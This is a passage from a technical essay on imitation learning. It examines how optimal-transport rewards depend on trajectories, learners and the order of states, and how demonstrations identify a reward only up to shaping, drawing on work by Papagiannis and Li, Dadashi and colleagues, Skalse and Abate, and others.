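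No ordinary reward on positions ranks rollouts the same way the transport cost does. Suppose some reward $r$ did. The transport cost ranks (0, 4) above (0, 0), and these differ only in the second step, so $r(4)>r(0)$. It also ranks (0, 4) above (4, 4), and these differ only in the first step, so $r(0)>r(4)$, which is a contradiction. Discounting doesn't remove the contradiction, because it multiplies both sides of each comparison by the same positive number.

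If B were maximising a reward on positions and moving carried no penalty, B would have to be indifferent between 0 and 4, since otherwise it would spend all its time at the better one. A demonstrator with that reward would value (0, 0) and (0, 4) equally, yet (0, 0) has a transport cost of 2 because it lacks the required share of time at 4.

Demonstrator A stays at 3, so every coupling sends all the learner's mass there. A step at position $x$ in a rollout of $T$ steps therefore always earns $-|x-3|/T$, wherever the other steps are. A step's reward depends on the other steps when the demonstrator visits several places, because the coupling must then divide the learner's steps among them. This is the case in most recordings worth learning from.

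### What each method's reward depends on

In *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, Papagiannis and Li (2020) warned early that their method can give the same state-action pair very different rewards in different trajectories, which can make the learner's objective hard to optimise. The method, Sinkhorn Imitation Learning, solves an entropy-regularised transport problem between a complete learner trajectory and a demonstration. Each step's reward, which they call a "reward proxy", is the negative of its share of the transport cost.

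Their remedy is to sharpen the signal with a learned ground cost. A neural network $f_w$ turns each state-action pair into a list of features, and the cost between a learner pair $x$ and a demonstrator pair $y$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between their features:

$$c_w(x,y)=1-\frac{f_w(x)\cdot f_w(y)}{\|f_w(x)\|\,\|f_w(y)\|}.$$

In every round, the algorithm pairs each learner trajectory with a randomly chosen demonstration, computes the rewards, adjusts the network to increase the transport cost, and then improves the policy. The reward at a step therefore depends on the rest of the trajectory, on which demonstration the algorithm drew, and on a network trained against the current learner. The same trajectory and demonstration would generally produce different rewards a hundred rounds later.

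Papagiannis and Li do offer a link to inverse reinforcement learning, and it deserves a close look because it would be the natural defence of their reward as a preference. For the penalty on rewards in Ho and Ermon's scheme, whose conjugate measures the gap between learner and demonstrator, they choose

$$\psi_{\mathcal W}(r)=-\mathcal W(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)+\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\rho_E}[r],$$

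where $\mathcal W$ is the Sinkhorn distance under the learned cost. To find the conjugate, they maximise $\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\rho_E}[r]-\psi_{\mathcal W}(r)$ over $r$. But substituting their penalty cancels every term containing $r$ and leaves $\mathcal W(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)$. All rewards score equally well, so the step that is supposed to infer a reward doesn't prefer any of them. The penalty also contains the learner's occupancy measure, whereas Ho and Ermon's penalty depends on the reward alone. The algebra recovers the distance, but it gives no reason to think that the transport reward is the demonstrator's.

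*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) replaces the optimal coupling with a greedy one so that the learner can receive a reward during the episode. At each step, the algorithm assigns the learner's mass to the nearest recorded state-action pairs that still have capacity, penalizes the learner for the distance, and reduces the remaining capacity. When the recording and the episode have the same length, each step uses the nearest available recorded pair and removes it until the next episode.

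The greedy coupling satisfies the same row and column sums as any other coupling, so its cost is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. In Dadashi and colleagues' example with three states on a line, the greedy cost is 7 and the optimal cost is 5, because the algorithm assigns a recorded state to an earlier step when saving it for a later one would have lowered the total cost.

For B, the first visit to 0 costs 0, and a second visit costs 2 because only position 4 is left. Visiting 1 and then 0 costs 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, because the step at 1 uses up position 0. Visiting 0 and then 1 costs 1.5. The reward for visiting a position therefore depends on which positions earlier steps in the episode have used up. Dadashi and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the cost non-stationary and the reward "episodic history dependent".

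They also note, in the method's favour, that the demonstrations fully determine the rule for turning a history into a reward, so the rule doesn't change as the learner improves. The same history earns the same reward in round 1 and round 1,000. The reward is relative to the learner only in that it depends on the current episode, whereas the reward in Sinkhorn Imitation Learning also depends on the progress of training.

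The reward works as a training signal. Dadashi and colleagues used it to train a simulated humanoid to an average score above 7,000 from a single demonstration, and they describe their method as the first to do so consistently. Other researchers had treated a score of about 5,000 as success, but that score corresponds to standing still.

Optimal Transport Reward labelling, an offline method from Luo and colleagues, gives each step a reward that depends on the other steps in its logged trajectory. When there are several demonstrations, the algorithm solves a separate transport problem for each and keeps the rewards from the demonstration that gives the trajectory the highest total reward.

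Under this last rule, the ranking of two rollouts can depend on how the demonstrator's behaviour is divided into recordings. Suppose B still spends half its time at 0 and half at 4, but each position has its own recording. The rollout (0, 0) matches one recording perfectly and gets a total reward of 0, while (0, 4) gets −2 against either recording. If a single recording visits both positions, the totals are reversed.

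Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, dealt with demonstrations that record states but no actions. They compare transitions, meaning pairs of consecutive states, and define the reward for a transition as

$$\tilde r_t(s_t,s_{t+1}\mid\tau_\pi,\tau_E,P)=-\sum_j d\big((s_t,s_{t+1})_\pi,(s_j,s_{j+1})_E\big)\,P_{t,j}.$$

Here $\tau_\pi$ is the learner's trajectory, $\tau_E$ is the demonstration, and $P$ is the coupling between them. The notation is unusually explicit, since each term to the right of the vertical bar is something the reward depends on besides the transition. There is no learned cost and no adversary, so the reward for a given trajectory and demonstration doesn't change with training.

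### Old rewards and a circular bound

Chang and colleagues wanted to train on stored experience to avoid collecting new trajectories for every update. They point out that a reward computed from an earlier policy's trajectory no longer corresponds to the current learner's distance from the demonstration. An ordinary reward, such as one point for picking up a cup, doesn't have this problem because it doesn't change when the policy does.

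They justify reusing the old rewards with a bound. Let $\pi_n$ be the current policy and $\pi_{n-m}$ the policy from $m$ rounds earlier. Assume that the current policy is at least as good as every earlier one by the transport objective, $J(\pi_n)\ge J(\pi_{n-m})$. Then, they argue,

$$W_1(\tau_{\pi_n},\tau_E)\;\le\;-\sum_t \tilde r_t(\tau_{\pi_{n-m}}),$$

where the old rewards on the right come from the old trajectory's optimal coupling. Stale rewards would then overstate the current distance but never understate it, so reducing the overstated distance would be a reasonable goal.

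The right-hand side is the old trajectory's Wasserstein distance, and $J$ is minus the expected distance, so the bound just restates the monotonic-improvement assumption with its sign reversed. Strictly, it is slightly stronger than the assumption supports, because $J$ is an average over trajectories and an unlucky rollout from the new policy may be worse than a lucky one from the old. The bound also covers only the total for a whole trajectory, while an off-policy algorithm learns from individual steps.

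This can go wrong in the corridor. Suppose the store contains (0, 0), with rewards −1 and −1, and the newer rollout (0, 4), with rewards 0 and 0. If the rewards are assigned to positions, the stored average is −2/3 for position 0 and 0 for position 4. A learner that goes wherever the average is highest will now stay at 4, which raises the distance from 0 to 2. Following the old rewards therefore breaks the assumption meant to justify using them.

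The method does very well in practice. Chang and colleagues ran the comparison below with one demonstration, no recorded actions and a limit of one million environment steps. They used the state-only version of Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning and modified Sinkhorn Imitation Learning by replacing each action with the next state. A score of 1 equals the demonstrator's average.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
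|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, with the TD3 algorithm | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Sinkhorn Imitation Learning | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.17 | −0.41 | 0.07 |

The comparison disadvantages Sinkhorn Imitation Learning, which can't reuse old trajectories and which Papagiannis and Li originally trained for about 12.5 million steps on most tasks. For the top row, Chang and colleagues dropped the learned cost that Papagiannis and Li had added to cope with inconsistent rewards and mixed in stale rewards, yet still got nearly perfect imitation on four of five tasks. Evidently a reward can be inconsistent from one trajectory to the next and still help a learner imitate the demonstrator.

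More recent work leaves the inconsistency in place. *FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) cuts the learner's behaviour into short windows and compares each window with several randomly sampled segments of the demonstration, giving more weight to the segments that match best. It then differentiates the costs through a physics simulator to find how each action should change. A value network predicts the reward after each window ends.

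Later actions in a window can change the rewards of earlier ones, which makes it harder for the value network to estimate values. Cândido Ramos and colleagues state that the network is "not an exact value function for a fixed Markov reward", where a Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. They treat it as a useful approximation and use it to train a simulated humanoid driven by 152 muscles. Their method does not require the reward to be a preference.

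### Are offline labels fixed?

The obvious objection is that Luo and colleagues have already solved the problem, since their program computes every label before training starts and the reward therefore can't respond to the learner. They present this as a practical advantage because any offline algorithm can use the labelled data without modification.

It is a real improvement, and the phrase "relative to the learner" no longer quite fits these labels. But the labels are fixed per trajectory, not per state. If the log contains both (0, 0) and (0, 4), then position 0 permanently carries the labels −1, −1 and 0. Zhu and colleagues note that the same state may receive different labels across episodes, and list this as one of the approach's two main limitations.

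An offline algorithm that expects one reward per state will in effect average the conflicting labels, and the average depends on which other trajectories are in the log. For simplicity, this example ignores actions and the exponential rescaling. If the log has nine copies of (0, 0) and one of (0, 4), position 0 has eighteen labels of −1 and one of 0, which average about −0.95. With one copy of (0, 0) and nine of (0, 4), the average is about −0.18, although B is the same in both cases. Adding more bad trajectories through a position that B likes lowers the position's average label.

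So offline labelling replaces dependence on the current learner with dependence on the earlier agents that filled the log. This may be harmless for control, because trajectories close to the demonstration still receive higher total rewards than trajectories far from it, and an offline algorithm can exploit that. But a measure of B's preferences shouldn't depend on how many incompetent agents had walked down the same corridor.

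### A better defence, for whole trajectories

A defender of transport rewards can give up on individual states and retreat to whole trajectories. For a fixed demonstration and ground cost, define

$$G(\tau)=-W_1(\tau,\tau_E).$$

Then $G(0,0)=-2$ and $G(0,4)=0$ at every stage of training, for every learner. Only the division of the total among the steps varies. People also have preferences in which the value of one step depends on earlier ones. A diner may want soup and then fish, but want a second bowl of soup less than the first. The diner still has preferences, even though the value of soup depends on what came before.

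This defence works for the methods of Luo and colleagues and of Chang and colleagues, provided there is a single demonstration. The greedy method has its own fixed score for whole trajectories, but that score differs from $G$. The defence doesn't work for Sinkhorn Imitation Learning while its ground cost is still changing.

It is a good answer to the charge that the reward depends on the learner, and it narrows the sceptical view considerably. But the preference that remains is rather thin. Whatever the demonstrator did gets the top score by construction, and the ground cost, which the designer usually picks, determines how far everything else falls below it. If someone was recorded taking a wrong turn, $G$ implies that they prefer the wrong turn to every correction of it.

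Scoring trajectories one at a time is also stricter than matching occupancy measures. A learner might toss a coin before each episode, then stay at 0 for heads or at 4 for tails. Over many episodes it spends half its time at each position, exactly like B, so the Wasserstein distance between the two occupancy measures is 0. But every episode scores −2 against a recording that visits both positions. If B also chooses one position per day and the recording happens to cover two days, $G$ penalises the learner for behaving exactly as B does. The correct comparison depends on whether B cares about variety within an episode, which can't be determined from the transport calculation.

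### Subgoals in the wrong order

Falling back on whole trajectories has another problem, because $G$ ignores the order of states. The rollout (4, 0) gets the same perfect score as (0, 4) when compared with the recording of B going from 0 to 4.

*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample of this kind on a small grid. The task is to pass through a set of subgoals clockwise, but a learner that visits them counter-clockwise receives the same transport reward as one that does the task correctly. A robot that has to grasp a tool before using it to push a bottle would fail if it reversed the order.

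The occupancy measures in the underlying theory depend slightly on order, because discounting gives earlier visits more mass. With $\gamma=0.9$ and two steps, the weights are about 0.526 and 0.474, so (0, 4) and (4, 0) are about 0.21 apart. By comparison, (0, 0) and (0, 4) are about 1.89 apart. Trajectory methods usually weight all steps equally, which removes even this difference.

Matching transitions, as Chang and colleagues do, restores some of the order, because moving from 0 to 4 is different from moving from 4 to 0. But different orderings can still contain the same transitions. A learner that starts at 2, visits 1, returns to 2, visits 3 and returns to 2 makes the same moves as one that visits 3 first. If position 2 is a kitchen counter, 1 is the sink and 3 is the chopping board, the method doesn't distinguish a cook who washes her hands before chopping the vegetables from one who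 washes them afterward.

The greedy coupling's sensitivity to order doesn't help, because it depends only on the learner's order. The transport cost of visiting 0 and 1 is 1.5 or 2.5 depending on which the learner visits first, and shuffling the recording of B would change neither number.

Researchers have tried to make these rewards account for time. Dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition, only allows matches that move forward through both recordings. But Huey and colleagues show that it can match many learner frames to one subgoal, so a learner stuck at the second subgoal can score as well as one that finishes. TemporalOT compares short stretches of video and forbids matches between frames that are too far apart in time. This works if the learner and demonstrator move at a similar pace, but fails if the demonstrator paused or the video skips. Zhu and colleagues also describe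 a method that compares both where each agent is now and where it will be a few steps later, which distinguishes agents passing through the same place in opposite directions.

Huey and colleagues' own remedy, ORCA, drops the transport problem. It scores how fully the learner has covered the frames of the demonstration in the right order. Let $P_{t,j}=e^{-\lambda d(o_t,\tilde o_j)}$ measure how closely the learner's frame at time $t$ resembles demonstration frame $j$, with $\lambda$ setting how quickly the score falls with distance. The coverage of the first $j$ frames by time $t$ is

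$$C_{t,j}=\max\{C_{t-1,j},\;C_{t,j-1}P_{t,j}\}.$$

At each time step, the learner either keeps its previous coverage or extends its coverage of the earlier frames to frame $j$. For a demonstration with $n$ frames, the reward at time $t$ is $C_{t,n-1}P_{t,n}$. This is high only if the learner is now at the final frame and has already covered the others in order.

For the recording of B with $\lambda=1$, the rollout (0, 4) earns about 0.02 and then 1, while (4, 0) earns about 0.02 twice. The totals are about 1.02 and 0.04, so the two no longer tie. The reward for being at position 4 still depends on history, since it is 1 after a visit to 0 and about 0.02 without one. Unlike the transport reward, it doesn't depend on what the learner does next.

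Huey and colleagues tested the reward on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. They kept the first fifth of each demonstration at its original speed and sped up the rest by a factor of five to ten. They scored the learner by its accumulated success as a fraction of the demonstrator's.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 |
| Ordinary optimal transport | 0.04 |
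| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Counting subgoals reached within a fixed distance | 0.16 |
| ORCA from the start | 0.49 |
| ORCA after initial training on TemporalOT | 0.50 |

On four humanoid posing tasks, the average return was 6.55 for TemporalOT, 43.3 for ORCA with initial training on TemporalOT, and 62.9 for ORCA without it. The initial training hurt because TemporalOT almost entirely failed on these tasks. It helped on Meta-World when Huey and colleagues left the demonstrations at their normal speed, raising ORCA's score from 0.33 to 0.57. Without the initial training, a robot on the tool task went straight for the bottle and left the tool behind, because its arm had started close enough to the tool to earn partial credit.

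The gap between 0.04 and 0.50 is large, but ignoring order may not explain all of it. Speeding up part of a video also changes the share of frames spent on each subgoal, and ordinary transport trains the learner to spend its time in the same proportions. A learner might fail because it does things in the wrong order or because it does them in the right order too slowly. The grid counterexample isolates the problem of order, and the Meta-World scores show that frame-by-frame matching has serious problems in practice.

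### Preferences about order

If a demonstrator cares about order, a transport reward computed from unordered states can't express that preference. Neither can any other reward on those states, including a Lipschitz critic, unless the state includes a record of the past. Huey and colleagues make the general point that the true reward in such tasks depends on the history. So insensitivity to order isn't specific to the primal form, although one might expect that form to capture order because it compares whole trajectories.

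Often the designer can fix this by enlarging the state. If the cook's state includes whether her hands are clean, chopping with dirty hands and chopping with clean hands become different states. The ground cost must also give that difference enough weight, which a distance dominated by the positions of her arms may not do. The designer therefore has to know in advance that clean hands matter, which is part of what watching her was meant to reveal.

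ORCA makes the opposite assumption, that order always matters, and rewards the learner for matching every frame of the demonstration in sequence. This is sensible for assembling a machine. But if a demonstrator puts on the left shoe first only out of habit, ORCA would still give a lower reward to a learner that starts with the right. Neither ORCA nor ordinary transport distinguishes the shoes from the hand-washing, where order does matter.

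A person watching the video would probably get both cases right, because people know about germs and shoes. A single recording doesn't contain that information. Several recordings might, if the demonstrator sometimes started with the right shoe but always washed her hands before chopping, but a method would have to compare them with each other. Luo and colleagues don't make that comparison, because they only pick the best-matching demonstration for each trajectory.

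## The view that a reward is recoverable only up to an equivalence class

A viewer who correctly guesses why the cook washes her hands first relies on assumptions about how people act on what they want. Researchers who study identifiability write such assumptions down and work out what follows from them. Their position, between the optimistic and sceptical views, is that a demonstrator can have a real reward that exists independently of any learner, and behaviour can reveal it, but only up to a class of rewards that would all have led to the same behaviour.

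*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses "behavioural model" to mean an account of how someone's choices depend on their reward. The paper is mainly for readers who want to know a demonstrator's true intentions, not just copy the behaviour.

A Wasserstein objective doesn't contain a behavioural model. If a demonstrator goes left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time at some position in the corridor, a Wasserstein learner tries to reproduce that split. The objective doesn't determine whether the steps to the right are mistakes, experiments or a taste for variety, or how much better left is than right. Xiao and colleagues' objective does include an entropy term, but they use it to keep the learner's behaviour random, not to model how the demonstrator chose.

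### What one demonstrator reveals

The standard behavioural model in this literature is a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The number $\lambda$, often called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. Such a demonstrator takes every action sometimes, and the better ones more often. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The probability of $a$ is then proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, so the frequencies measure both which action the demonstrator prefers and by how much. With $\lambda=1$, the 80/20 split means that left is worth $\log 4\approx 1.39$ more than right.

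But 1.39 is a difference in long-run value, and it doesn't determine how much of the advantage comes from the step itself and how much from where the step leads. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a 2021 theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that makes this exact. Every reward that explains the policy $\pi$ has the form

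$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

and $v$ can be any function of the state. The terms containing $v$ are potential-based shaping, with $-v$ as the potential. So one demonstrator in one environment identifies the reward up to shaping. In the corridor, with seven positions and three moves (left, stay and right), the reward is a table of 21 numbers. The demonstrator's choice probabilities supply 14 independent facts about the table and leave seven numbers free, one for each position.

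This result assumes that the temperature $\lambda$ is known. Otherwise the scale of the reward cannot be determined, because doubling both $\lambda$ and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. The result also assumes that the demonstrator visits every state. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) covers a wider family of bonuses than entropy, but requires the bonus to be steep, meaning that its slope becomes infinite as the probability of any action approaches zero. Steepness guarantees that the demonstrator gives every action a nonzero probability.

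A demonstrator who acts perfectly reveals much less than a noisy one. If the demonstrator goes left every time, left is at least as good as right, but we don't learn by how much. Each choice gives an inequality instead of an equation. For example, an optimal demonstrator who stays at position 3 could have a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, a reward of $-|x-3|$, or a reward of zero everywhere. These rewards disagree about whether position 2 is better than position 0. A noisier demonstrator would sometimes leave position 3, and how she returned would help settle the question.

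Skalse and Abate analyse three behavioural models: optimal choice, the entropy-maximising choice described above, and Boltzmann-rational choice. Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising demonstrators both pick better actions more often, but a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator judges each action as though she would act perfectly from then on, whereas an entropy-maximiser allows for her own future randomness. The same recording can imply different classes of rewards under these two models, so an observer has to choose between the models on grounds other than the recording.

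People don't fit any of the three models very well. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people are sensitive to risk and discount the future hyperbolically, whereas the usual models assume exponential discounting. Learning the behavioural model from the same data doesn't easily solve this problem. Skalse and Abate describe a theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a program inferring both the reward and the behavioural model from one stream of behaviour, guided by a preference for simple explanations, will always admit degenerate answers.

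### What happens when the environment changes

A reward that is correct up to shaping is as good as the true one in the original environment, but not when the transition law changes. For example, suppose an environment has two rooms, a kitchen and a study, each with a red button and a blue button. In either room, red leads to the kitchen and blue leads to the study. The demonstrator is indifferent to everything, so her true reward is zero, and she presses buttons at random.

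Adding a shaping term with potential 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the study, with $\gamma=0.9$, produces a table with rewards of 0 for red and 0.9 for blue in the kitchen, and −1 for red and −0.1 for blue in the study. From the kitchen, every sequence of button presses has a discounted total of zero. For example, going to the study gives 0.9 at once, and staying there then loses a discounted total of 0.9. The demonstrator's behaviour is therefore optimal under this table, as any other behaviour would be.

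Then an electrician swaps the wires, so red leads to the study and blue to the kitchen. Someone in the kitchen who keeps pressing blue now stays there and gets a reward of 0.9 at every step, which adds up to 9. A learner trained on this table would settle in the kitchen and press blue, although the demonstrator doesn't care where she is or what she presses. This happens because the rewards had cancelled only because they matched the old wiring.

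Rewards that depend on the next state add another kind of ambiguity. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state, and they argue that analyses restricted to states and actions miss important structure. Suppose a drinks machine gives coffee half the time and tea the other half. Pressing the button is worth 5 on average whether the reward is 10 for coffee and 0 for tea, or 0 for coffee and 10 for tea. Watching someone use this machine can't distinguish the two rewards, but on a new machine that gives only tea, pressing the button is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second. This ambiguity arises without any shaping, because the demonstrator's choices depend only on the reward averaged over possible next states.

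### Two demonstrators in different environments

Changed wiring can also help the observer. Suppose a second demonstrator, also with a reward of zero, lives in the rewired rooms and, like the first, presses buttons at random. If the shaped table were her reward, she would favour blue in the kitchen, so her behaviour rules that table out.

Rolland and colleagues give the general condition, for rewards that depend only on state and action. For a transition law $P$, the shaping terms form a space $\mathcal{U}_P$ with one dimension per state. Two demonstrators who share a reward but live under different laws $P^0$ and $P^1$ leave only the ambiguity that is shaping under both laws at once. A constant added to every reward always belongs to both spaces, so the best possible result is that nothing else does. Let $E$ be the matrix that copies a value for each state to all of that state's actions.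 The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\gamma P^0,\;\;E-\gamma P^1\,\big]=2|\mathcal{S}|-1,$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Each block has rank $|\mathcal{S}|$, and joining them loses one dimension for every dimension that the two shaping spaces share. A rank of $2|\mathcal{S}|-1$ therefore means that they share constants and nothing more. The original and rewired rooms meet the condition, with a rank of 3.

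The two demonstrators can share an environment if one is more patient than the other, because shaping terms cancel only for the discount factor they were built for. In the original rooms, someone with $\gamma=0.5$ who follows the shaped table gains 0.8 by moving from the kitchen to the study and staying there. An impatient demonstrator who still pressed buttons at random would therefore show that the table is wrong. A difference in patience isn't enough in every environment, and Rolland and colleagues give a separate rank condition for when it is. The same condition determines whether one demonstrator is enough when the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state.

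Some ambiguities remain however many demonstrators are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, when the state includes a variable that evolves entirely on its own, such as the weather. Someone who loves sunshine and someone indifferent to it may behave identically in every town, because neither can change the weather. The difference would show only if they could choose which town to live in, a choice that is missing from a model where the weather is always beyond their control.

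Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report from their earlier work that identifying a reward up to a constant is both necessary and sufficient for it to transfer exactly to any full-dimensional set of transition laws. A set is full-dimensional if it contains some law along with every small variation of that law's probabilities, so it can be very small. An observer who watches one demonstrator and doesn't restrict the class of rewards in advance therefore has no guarantee of exact transfer, even to environments that differ only slightly from the original. Exact transfer to one particular new environment can require less, because the remaining ambiguity is harmless if it is also shaping in that environment.

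### A recovered reward with the wrong sign

These theorems assume that the observer knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. In practice, observers can only estimate the policy's probabilities from recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed a small example to show how much this matters.

There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first demonstrator's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever she does. Her actions have no effect, so she chooses at random and would do the same under any reward that depended only on the state. In the second demonstrator's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this to $0.25+\beta$.

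The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero, so an observer who knew both policies exactly could recover the reward up to a constant. But when $\beta=0.01$, the second demonstrator only slightly prefers action 1 in state 0, because action 0 makes her just a little more likely to stay there. She takes action 0 about 49.8% of the time, and would take it about 50.2% of the time if her reward had the opposite sign. An observer with only recorded choices would need on the order of 100,000 of them in state 0 to tell the two rewards apart reliably.

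If the observer concludes that the reward is −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, the reverse of the truth, both demonstrators still look almost optimal. The observer then trains a new policy on this reward in a third world, where action 0 keeps the agent in state 0, action 1 moves it to state 1, and nothing ever leaves state 1. At each step in state 0, the new policy stays there with probability about 0.96. Under the true reward, it falls short of the best policy by about 4.81 when the two starting states are equally likely. (The formula printed for the third world has state 1 where it should have state 0 and gives a shortfall of about 1.14. The version described here reproduces the published figure.) All of the loss comes from runs that start in state 0, where the new policy achieves about 5.9, entropy bonus included, and the best policy about 15.5.

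The rank condition fails as a practical guide because it tests only whether two shaping spaces differ, not by how much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with principal angles, which extend the ordinary angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. All shaping spaces contain the constants, so the first principal angle between any two is always zero, and the second, $\theta_2$, is the one that matters here. It is about a third of a degree in their example with $\beta=0.01$ and about 84 degrees for the original and rewired rooms.

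The geometry resembles finding a ship from two bearings. Each demonstrator places the true reward somewhere within a narrow band. If the bands cross at a wide angle, the overlap is small, but if they are nearly parallel, the overlap is a long sliver, and the recovered reward can lie at the opposite end of it from the true one. If both demonstrators are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the recovered reward, a policy trained on that reward in any environment at all is within

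$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

of the best policy for the true reward. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the entropy bonus and the size of the problem. For the rooms, the angle multiplies the error by a little over 2. For the two-state example it multiplies the error by roughly 100,000.

Two environments can also look very different and still form a tiny angle. Suppose the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, regardless of the action. The two environments have exactly the same shaping space, so an observer who chose environments for their variety might pick both and learn nothing from the second.

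The bound is very weak. With the Shannon entropy used above, it includes a factor of $e^{2R/((1-\gamma)\lambda)}$, where $R$ is the largest reward. For $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, that is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Halving the temperature $\lambda$ squares this factor, so demonstrators who make fewer errors are again harder to learn from. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe them as covering the worst case. Their companion result for a single demonstrator guarantees less, namely that the reward transfers approximately to environments whose shaping space lies at a small angle to the original.

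A test of the theory used a grid world with wind, with one demonstrator in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger wind widened the angle between the two and brought the recovered reward closer to the true one. It also made policies trained on the recovered reward do better in a south wind and in a windless world with the controls shifted round. The experiment used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per demonstrator, while the Wasserstein methods often work from a single demonstration.

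In each round, their algorithm trains a policy on the current reward in each environment, then raises the reward where the demonstrators spend more time than the policies do and lowers it where they spend less. Each update therefore depends entirely on the gap between the demonstrators and the current learners, as a critic's does. The reward it returns, an average over all rounds, still comes with a guarantee about the demonstrators' own reward. That guarantee depends on the behavioural model and on using sufficiently different environments, and the update rule alone would not provide it. So the sceptic can't dismiss a reward just because a program built it by comparing a learner with a demonstrator.

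### Choosing where to watch

If some pairs of environments are much more informative than others, an observer who can choose between them should do so carefully. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study an observer who can ask the demonstrator to perform under any of a fixed set of transition laws. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's friction or mass, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

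The method measures how sensitive the demonstrator's best policy is to each possible change in the reward. Under a given law, some changes would alter her behaviour sharply, so a few demonstrations are enough to detect them. Shaping changes and changes at states she can't reach wouldn't alter it at all. The observer keeps a running total of the information gathered about each direction of change, and at each round picks the law under which the demonstrator would reveal the most about directions that are still poorly known. The sensitivity estimates are unreliable at the start, so the method first cycles through every law on the menu.

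Once the warm-up is over, the worst shortfall on any law in the menu shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/(nm)$ after $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations each. The rate depends on how many reward dimensions the menu can reveal, but not on the length of the menu. Cycling through the menu indefinitely has no such guarantee, because it keeps returning to laws that provide no new information. For a law outside the menu, the directions that no law in the menu reveals add an error that more demonstrations can't remove.

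Villin and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and a menu of ten laws. In an evenly diverse menu, a reward learned under any one law transfers poorly to all the others, while in an unevenly diverse menu, some pairs transfer well and others badly. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst shortfall over 1,000 laws the observer had not seen. The comparison included an earlier method that selects the law where the current reward estimate should do worst, an imitation method designed to be robust to changes in dynamics, and several methods that learn under only one law. The figures below are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

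| Method | Evenly diverse menu | Unevenly diverse menu |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing laws | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the menu | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Robust imitation | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one law | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one law | 18.18 | 24.36 |
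| GAIL, one law | 26.62 | 96.06 |

The bottom rows fit poorly with the traditional argument that a reward carries over to new environments better than a copied policy. When the demonstrations came from only one law, behavioural cloning beat inverse reinforcement learning on both menus. Learning a reward had an advantage when the demonstrations came from several laws.

A second experiment used a menu of 100 mazes with the same three goals but different walls. Active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. It often picked mazes in which the walls cut off every goal. These mazes are informative because a demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the squares she can reach.

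The version without a warm-up performed best in these tests, but the theorems don't cover it. Villin and colleagues can't calculate the right warm-up length and set it to a third of the budget. They also made the simulated demonstrator follow the assumed behavioural model exactly, at a known temperature, and gave the observer the transition laws. The guarantees still hold for a slightly irrational demonstrator, with an extra error proportional to how far she falls short of optimal. A human demonstrator's departures from the model could be larger and more systematic.

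### Measuring ambiguity with a transport distance

Baheri (2023), in *Understanding Reward Ambiguity Through Optimal Transport Theory in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applies optimal transport to the rewards themselves, whereas the methods discussed so far apply it to behaviour. He proposes to take all the rewards that explain a demonstrator's behaviour, measure the Wasserstein distance between each pair, and treat the average distance as the amount of ambiguity. The centroid, which is the reward with the smallest total distance to the others, would represent the set.

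If this worked, optimal transport would supply the account of equivalent rewards that a Wasserstein objective lacks. But the distance that Baheri uses in his proofs is

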